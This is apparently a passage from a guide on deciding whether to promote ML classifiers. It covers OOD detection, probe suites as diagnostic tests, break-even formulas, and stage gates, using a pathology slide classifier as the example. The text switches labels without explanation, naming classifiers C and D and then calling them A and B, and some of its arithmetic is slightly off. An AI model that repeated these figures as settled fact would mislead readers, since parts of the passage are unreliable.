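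A limited release can also miss a fault that users like. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the earlier evaluations had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so measuring how much they liked the model was a poor way to find this fault. Running the same trial with more users would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

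### Detecting unfamiliar inputs after promotion

Even after a careful release, new kinds of slide will arrive. An OOD detector scores each input and flags those that score below a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar slides through.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) found that more accurate classifiers made better detectors only up to a point, although developers have often assumed that greater accuracy improves detection. The study paired each of 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods, with 21 detectors and tested them on eight sets of unfamiliar images. Detection improved with in-distribution accuracy up to the standard version's 76.19% (rank correlation 0.38), then got slightly worse as accuracy rose further (−0.08).

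The decline is small, and the improvement comes mostly from the models trained to resist adversarial attacks, which had low accuracy and were poor at detection. An increase in accuracy is therefore no evidence of better detection, though the results don't give a team reason to avoid accurate models. Some training methods that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of training images, also compress the network's internal features, so the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

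The match between detector and model mattered more than either one alone. Several detectors did best or nearly best on the standard ResNet-50, probably because researchers had developed them on it. For models with more elaborate training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or other statistics of the network's features, which were usually more stable. A team that retrains its classifier should test the detector again, even if in-distribution accuracy has gone up.

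Detectors also differ in which familiar images they flag. The simplest one, which uses the highest class probability, separated unfamiliar images well from familiar ones that the classifier got right (an AUROC of 0.91), but much less well from familiar ones it got wrong (0.68). GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 0.90 on both. GRAM is therefore better for measuring unfamiliarity alone, but a hospital might prefer the simple detector, because a familiar slide with a wrong diagnosis is also worth sending to a pathologist, and GRAM was no better than chance at picking out such slides.

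Most of the unfamiliar images in these tests showed classes missing from the training data, so the results apply more to an unknown tumour type than to a new scanner.

### What happens to a flagged slide

Suppose the hospital handles 1,000 slides in a day, ten of which show an unknown type of tumour. The detector catches nine of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, so about 59 slides go to a pathologist. If the classifier would have misdiagnosed those nine and 3% of the other flagged slides, it would have been wrong on about 18% of the flagged slides.

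Flagging a slide is worthwhile only if

r < q · h

where q is the chance that the classifier is wrong on a flagged slide, h is the harm of a wrong diagnosis, and r is the cost of the alternative, including any harm it causes. Let h be 100. If a pathologist reads the slide the same day, r might be 1, far below 0.18 × 100 = 18. If nobody is free and the slide waits three weeks, r might be 30, and the patient would have been better off with the classifier's answer.

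The alternative also has to handle a sudden rise in flagged slides. If the laboratory changes its stain and the detector starts flagging 60% of slides, the department will receive 600 when it expected about 60. The team needs a plan for this, such as suspending the classifier and returning to the old procedure. The rise is also an early sign of a shift, and the team can notice it without labels.

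Some systems have no safe alternative when they need one. A car that detects an unfamiliar scene can pull over on a quiet street, but stopping in a freeway lane may be more dangerous than driving on. An agent can usually stop and ask a person if the detector runs before the agent makes a payment or deletes a file.

The team should therefore test the alternative along with the detector. Before promotion, it can send a few slides of an excluded tumour type through the whole system on an ordinary working day and measure how long a pathologist's diagnosis takes to appear in the record.

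## Weighing probe results against benchmark results

Suppose two new classifiers, C and D, reach the stage gate. On the benchmark, which uses ordinary slides, C is right 95% of the time and D 93%. On the probe, which uses slides from a new make of scanner, C is right 70% of the time and D 78%. The team has to decide how much weight to give C's two-point lead on the benchmark and D's eight-point lead on the probe.

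### The break-even share of shifted cases

B's lead is larger, but it may apply to very few patients. Let p be the share of slides that will come from the new scanner. The expected accuracies are

A: 0.95(1 − p) + 0.70p

B: 0.93(1 − p) + 0.78p

Both classifiers are right on 90% of all slides when p is 20%. A is better when p is below 20%, and B when it is above.

An error on a shifted slide may also do more harm. For example, the hospital with the new scanner might have no specialist who would notice a wrong diagnosis. If such an error costs k times as much as an ordinary one, the break-even share is

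p = 2 / (2 + 8k) = 1 / (1 + 4k)

where 2 and 8 are the two leads in percentage points. The share falls to 11% for k = 2, about 4.8% for k = 5 and 2.4% for k = 10.

If 10% of slides come from the new scanner, A is the better choice at k = 1 and B at k = 5, so whoever sets k can decide the outcome. *agent-risk* (2026), which assesses changes to AI agents, warns that a deployer could choose a measure of loss that favours approval. For this reason, k belongs in the plan the team fixes before testing.

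The break-even share also has a wide margin of error. If the team tested each classifier on its own sample of 400 new-scanner slides, the 95% interval for B's lead runs from about 2 to 14 points. For k = 1, the break-even share could then be from 12.5% to 50%. Testing both classifiers on the same slides usually narrows the range.

The team may be able to use both models. Image files normally record the make of scanner, so a short program could send ordinary slides to A and new-scanner slides to B. With p at 20%, this raises accuracy from 90% to 91.6%. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, evaluates the whole deployment policy, including such routing, instead of each model separately. However, the team would have to probe and maintain a second classifier, and the router could also fail.

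### When nobody knows the share

Expected accuracy is a linear function of p, so when p is uncertain, only its average matters. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the new scanner will supply 5% of slides, and a 20% chance that the hospitals will replace their old machines, raising the new scanner's share to 45%. The average is 13%. With k = 1, that is below the break-even share, so A's expected accuracy is 0.7 points higher. With k = 5, B has the lower expected loss.

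A worst-case rule compares the classifiers only under the least favourable conditions. At a share of 45%, A is right on about 84% of slides and B on about 86%, so the rule picks B. It would still pick B if the chance of a 45% share were one in a thousand. If the team had set the upper limit at 15%, the rule would have picked A. The choice therefore depends on the upper limit, which is often the number the team knows least about.

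Worst-case rules are more defensible when a bad outcome can't be made up for later, or when nobody can estimate even rough probabilities for the outcomes. Expected loss is the better guide for a classifier that processes thousands of slides a year and whose errors are similarly serious.

The team may also be able to find out which share to expect before choosing. It would then pick A for 5% and B for 45%, and its expected accuracy would be 92.25%, compared with 91.75% if it chooses A now. That is five fewer errors per 1,000 slides, which easily justifies calling the hospitals' purchasing departments.

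Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, calculate when further measurement is worth its cost. In one example, the benchmark covered a material's formation energy, but the decision depended on a different property, its band gap. Decisions based on the benchmark predictions were wrong for 20.3% of materials. Measuring the band gap wherever the benchmark left doubt reduced this to 0.128%. The break-even price of a measurement is

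(fall in the rate of wrong decisions) / (share of cases measured)

In the first example, the break-even price of measurement is about 20.7% of the cost of one wrong decision. In a second example, on toxic chemicals, the benchmark led to wrong decisions only 1.19% of the time, and the break-even price was 1.18%. Both calculations are favourable to measurement, because the rule sent more than 97% of cases for measurement and measurement settled each case directly, whereas a probe of 400 slides leaves more doubt.

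### A probe suite as a diagnostic test

The break-even calculation helps to choose between components, but the best candidate may still not be good enough to promote. Call a component fragile if it would break its contract in use, and sound if it would not. Suppose 20% of the components that reach the gate are fragile, and that the probe suite fails 60% of fragile components and 10% of sound ones. These rates are illustrative. For 100 components, they give:

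| | Fragile | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the suite | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Fail the suite | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A component that passes has a 10% chance of being fragile (8 in 80), half the original risk of 20%. One that fails has a 60% chance (12 in 20), so two in five failures are false alarms.

The same result is easier to adapt when expressed as odds. The odds of fragility start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. A failure multiplies them by a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.1 = 6, and a pass multiplies them by a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44.

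A harder suite isn't necessarily better, because it may also flag more safe components. Kaur compares two tests that each catch 90% of unsafe models. The first wrongly flags 10% of safe models, and the second wrongly flags 85%. Passing the first test divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. Passing the second divides them by only 1.5, and even five independent passes divide them by less than eight. Readers therefore need to know how often a suite flags safe components as well as how many components it rejects.

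The starting chance that a component is fragile matters as much as the suite. If only 2% of components were fragile, one that failed the probe would have an 11% chance of being fragile. If half were fragile, one that passed would still have a 31% chance. Benchmark accuracy and the record of similar components can help set the starting chance. But if in-distribution accuracy closely predicts the probe score, the probe adds little, and multiplying by the full likelihood ratio would count the same evidence twice.

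### Estimating the suite's error rates

A team could replace the illustrative rates with its own by checking which past components broke their contracts in use, but it sees outcomes only for the components it promoted. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study this problem, known as selective labels, for predictions in medicine and elsewhere.

Suppose the team knows from its records that 80 of 100 components passed and eight of those proved fragile. If 12 of the 20 blocked components were also fragile, the suite has the rates in the table. But if only two of the 20 were, the suite failed 2 of 10 fragile components and 18 of 90 sound ones, which is 20% of each. Its results would then be no help in telling fragile components from sound ones, but the records of promoted components would be the same in both cases.

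The team can get the missing results by putting some blocked components through a silent trial. It can also run the current suite on old components whose history it knows, but this makes the suite look better than it is if developers built its probes from those components' failures. Statistical corrections can help when past decisions followed recorded reasons, but not if the team has never observed a component that failed.

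The other obstacle is small sample sizes. If the suite catches six of ten components known to be fragile, the 95% interval for its catch rate runs from 26% to 88%. With the other rates unchanged, the chance that a component that passes is fragile could then be anywhere from 3% to 17%. Most teams will have to treat their estimate as a range and check whether the decision changes within it.

### The cost of blocking a sound component

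Let f be the chance that a component is fragile, H the harm of promoting a fragile one and L the loss from blocking a sound one. Promotion has the lower expected cost when f · H < (1 − f) · L, which means

f < L / (L + H)

To estimate L, the team needs to know how well people do the work without the component. Suppose the hospital's current procedure gets 88% of slides right, a sound classifier would get 92% right, and the hospital reads 3,000 slides a month. Each month of delay leads to about 120 more wrong diagnoses, so if a false alarm delays promotion by three months, L is 360. A fragile classifier that gets only 80% right would add 240 wrong diagnoses a month compared with the current procedure. If the hospital needs a year to notice, H is 2,880, and the highest acceptable chance of fragility is 360/(360 + 2,880), or about 11%. For a component that has passed the illustrative suite,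 the chance of fragility is just below that limit.

The suite's result can change the decision only if the limit lies between the 10% chance after a pass and the 60% chance after a failure, which means the harm H is between two thirds of L and nine times L. If H is below that range, the team would promote even a component that failed. A pass would not be enough evidence for promotion if H is above it, so the team should then improve the suite or choose a safer next stage.

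People tend to underestimate L, the loss from blocking a good component. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) points out that poor decisions often prompt reviews that trace them to the AI, while good decisions are rarely reviewed. A decision-maker may therefore have a selfish reason to avoid a system that would improve outcomes. The same bias can affect a stage gate. A misdiagnosis by a promoted classifier produces an incident report, but nobody files a report on a patient whom a blocked classifier would have diagnosed correctly. A team that uses incident reports to estimate both the harm from promoting bad components and the loss from blocking good ones will block too much.

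### Four ways of combining the scores

Teams and researchers combine benchmark and probe results in several ways. The table applies each method to A and B, taking the scores at face value and assuming that 10% of slides come from the new scanner.

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Benchmark first, with the probe as a tie-breaker | A |
| Veto below 75% on the probe, then benchmark | B |
| Average weighted by share of slides | A (92.5% against 91.5%) |
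| Average weighted by share and harm, with k = 5 | B (cost of 17.3 against 19.5 per 100 slides) |
| Minimum of 90% on the benchmark and 80% on the probe | Neither |

The best argument for putting benchmark results ahead of probe results is that a benchmark is usually much larger than a probe, and its ranking of models often holds after a distribution shift. *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026) explains that selecting by validation score stays useful as long as the candidates keep roughly the same order, even if the new setting is much harder for all of them.

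Experiments on choosing training settings give this rule some support. For ordinary training, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found an average accuracy in unfamiliar domains of 67.0% when they chose settings by ID score and 63.8% when they used accuracy on left-out training domains. Most of that gap comes from ColoredMNIST, a dataset of digits whose colour is correlated with the label. Across the other six datasets, the averages are 69.5% and 68.7%. Choosing settings on data from the target domain, the ideal probe, gave 68.9% over all seven datasets, only about two points more than choosing by ID score.

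*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), which tests models on new combinations of familiar attributes such as shape and colour, also found that selection by ID score usually beat selection by an OOD score or a mix of the two. In *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), the setting with the best ID score was also the best of the four settings on average over three sets of polyp images. In five of six searches, the setting with the best ID score wasn't the best on at least one OOD test set, but some of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

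Clinical evidence shows when the rule works and when it fails. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) trained chest X-ray models on two American collections and tested them on a Spanish one. Choosing settings by in-distribution score gave an AUROC of 0.862, while choosing them by score on a third American collection gave 0.845. The difference is close to the variation between repeated runs.

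The researchers then planted a strong spurious cue in intensive-care records used to predict deaths in hospital. The cue agreed with the outcome for 80% to 100% of patients in the training regions, 50% in an intermediate region used for model selection and 10% in the test region. Models chosen by in-distribution (ID) score had an AUROC of 0.305 in the test region, far worse than chance. Those chosen by their score in the intermediate region reached 0.678, though a model that never saw the cue scored about 0.87. When the cue agreed with the outcome for only 60% to 80% of training patients, choosing models on the intermediate region no longer gave an advantage (0.697 against 0.694).

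Zhang and colleagues designed the intermediate region to lie between training and test conditions, so its success is unsurprising. They advise selecting models on data closest to where the hospital will use them. This strongly supports preferring a probe from the intended hospital, but only weakly supports preferring one that merely differs from the training data. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) notes that, in general, the best model can't be reliably chosen using a validation set from a different distribution. That applies to the benchmark, and equally to the second hospital's slides if the classifier will be used at a third.

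The case against putting the benchmark first is that the benchmark can't detect a reversal like the one between A and B. Mansouri and Arai call a benchmark complete for a decision only if candidates with the same benchmark evidence always require the same action. In their small image test, a median of 22.7% of questions about robustness to corruption remained unresolved even when each classifier's answer to the clean image, its confidence and whether it was right were known, and reanalysing the same evidence can't resolve them. A tie-breaker is also rarely used if a tie means identical scores. If the team counts anything within two points as a tie, the rule picks B, so the choice depends largely on how close scores must be to count as tied.

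Under a **veto** rule, no benchmark score can make up for a failed probe. This is especially useful where a component could do something unacceptable, such as sending home patients with an unknown type of tumour. But like any rule that requires a pass on every probe, it blocks more sound components as the suite grows. An unrealistic probe is especially harmful as a veto, because it can block a component for a fault that no patient would encounter.

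With the right weights, a **weighted average** is the expected loss, and nothing else on the list minimises total harm. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a more exact version that applies importance weighting to the validation loss. But the team has to know the weights, and equal weights have no special justification. An average also lets a small gain on common cases offset a disastrous drop on rare ones. If 2% of slides are shifted and all errors count equally, a one-point gain on ordinary slides offsets a 49-point drop on shifted ones.

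Under a rule of **separate minimums**, the component must meet a minimum standard for each property the team needs, including benchmark accuracy. The Stanford experiments that CSET summarises support this rule, since most changes to a classifier improved only one kind of reliability. The rule also fits the definition CSET cites from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which describes reliability as the ability to perform as required under given conditions. That definition leaves the developer to specify both the requirement and the conditions.

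Existing standards can set demanding numerical minimums. According to Lohn, the safety levels for rarely used functions in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, range from about one failure in ten uses to one in 10,000. B is wrong on 22% of new-scanner slides, so it wouldn't reach even the lowest level on its own. But the levels apply to whole systems, and a pathologist's check could catch some of B's errors.

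The argument against minimum scores is that they let tiny differences decide the outcome. If the minimum probe score is 80%, a component scoring 79.9% on the probe and 99% on the benchmark fails, while one scoring 80.1% and 90% passes. Minimum scores also don't rank the components that pass or show whether the best failing component would still improve on current practice.

*RADE* combines two of these approaches. It subtracts the expected cost of failures from a system's benefits where those failures can be priced, and sets fixed limits on harms that can't be. For a stage gate, this suggests setting a few minimums for the worst outcomes, which a component must meet whatever its benchmark results, and weighing all other failures by expected cost.

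### What should make a probe count for more

The break-even formula also shows how much weight a probe result deserves. B has the lower expected cost when

(p / (1 − p)) · k · r > 2/8

where r is the share of the lead on the probe that the team expects to see in use. A more common shift raises p and greater harm raises k, and either one gives the probe more weight. Because they multiply, a rare shift can still dominate the decision if its errors are harmful enough.

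The probe's realism determines r. For a random sample of slides from the intended hospital, r is close to 1. For a synthetic probe, the team can estimate r by testing earlier components on both synthetic and real slides and fitting a line to the differences. In the earlier street-scene comparison, performance on synthetic and real fog had a correlation of only 0.349. If the scores are equally spread out on both kinds of image, r is also about 0.35, and with k = 5 the break-even share rises from 4.8% to 12.5%. If r is zero, the probe shouldn't affect the choice.

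Carmakers use a similar calculation. Lohn describes how ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, rates each hazard from 1 to 3 for severity, 1 to 4 for exposure (how likely the situation is) and 1 to 3 for controllability (how hard it is for a driver to prevent harm). In the table Lohn reproduces, the sum of these ratings alone determines the required safety level. A total of 10 requires level D, the strictest, 9 requires C, 8 requires B, 7 requires A, and lower totals require none. An airbag that inflates for no reason is a level D hazard, and a failure of both rear lights is level A. Severity and exposure correspond roughly to k and p in the formula for choosing between components A and B. Controllability has no counterpart in that formula, but it affects how much harm a fragile component can do before somebody stops it.

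### Fitting the gate to the next stage

H is smaller for stages that are easier to reverse, so the team can accept more doubt. The table applies the earlier limit, L / (L + H), to four possible next stages, using made-up ratios of H to L.

| Next stage | H / L | Highest acceptable chance of fragility | After a failed suite (60%) | After a passed suite (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | 0.2 | 83% | Proceed | Proceed |
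| Limited release, with every diagnosis checked | 2 | 33% | Stop | Proceed |
| Full release, with faults found within a year | 8 | 11% | Stop | Proceed |
| Release that the team can't withdraw | 24 | 4% | Stop | Stop |

So a failed probe needn't stop a silent trial, which may be the easiest way to find out whether the failure was a false alarm. Passing the suite isn't enough to justify a release the team can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. If the component also passes a silent trial that catches 80% of fragile components and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, the chance that it is fragile falls from 10% to about 2.3%, below the 4% limit. This calculation assumes that the trial and the suite don't tend to miss the same fragile components. If both used slides from the same hospital, passing the trial would be weaker evidence that the component is sound.

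Other industries differ in how much they rely on gradual release. In Lohn's comparison, regulators have let self-driving cars operate in small numbers and confined areas because an early accident would be limited in scale. A single accident at a nuclear plant could be catastrophic, so the nuclear industry works harder to estimate and reduce risks before operation starts. Drug developers produce many candidates and expect most to fail certification. That strategy suits a machine-learning team that can train another classifier cheaply but would be wasteful for one that can afford only one training run.

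OpenAI's safeguards for frontier models also vary by stage, but containment during research lowers H only if it works. A model that can reach the internet during a research test may do irreversible harm, so the team should base the ratio on what the component can reach, not on the name of the stage.

### Running the example

These calculations suggest a procedure for the gate:

1. Before testing, record estimates of p, k and r, the minimum for each essential property, and the values of H and L for the next stage.
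2. Remove any component that hasn't shown that it meets every minimum.
3. Compare the expected costs of the remaining components and of the current procedure.
4. Repeat the comparison with the lowest and highest plausible estimates, and investigate any number that changes the choice.
5. Use the chance of fragility to decide which stage the chosen component may enter.

Suppose the team records p = 10%, k = 5 and r = 0.8, and requires at least 70% accuracy on new-scanner slides because pathologists will review those diagnoses. It tests both classifiers on 400 such slides. A's 95% interval runs from about 65% to 75%. The team can't tell whether A meets the minimum, so it drops A. It keeps B because B's whole interval, from about 74% to 82%, is above the minimum.

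The expected-cost formula also favours B, since 0.11 × 5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.44, which is more than 0.25. But if p, the share of new-scanner slides, turns out to be 5%, the left side falls to 0.21 and A has the lower expected cost. A fails the minimum in either case. If the team later retrains A and it passes, p will be the first number to check.

B still has to beat the current procedure and pass the rest of the suite. If it does both, its chance of being fragile is 10% at the illustrative rates. That is low enough for a limited release with every diagnosis checked, and barely low enough for a full release. Because the 10% is so uncertain, the limited release is the sensible choice.

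*R-BED* (2026) observes that standards and guidance usually leave organisations to work out how test results lead to a decision. It recommends keeping the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision separate, and giving evidence review and expiry dates. For B, the result is 78% on 400 slides. The assessment is that the slides were a random sample from one hospital over one month, and the decision is a limited release. If the team later learns that the hospital had already set aside its worst slides, it can correct the assessment and reconsider the release without rerunning the test.
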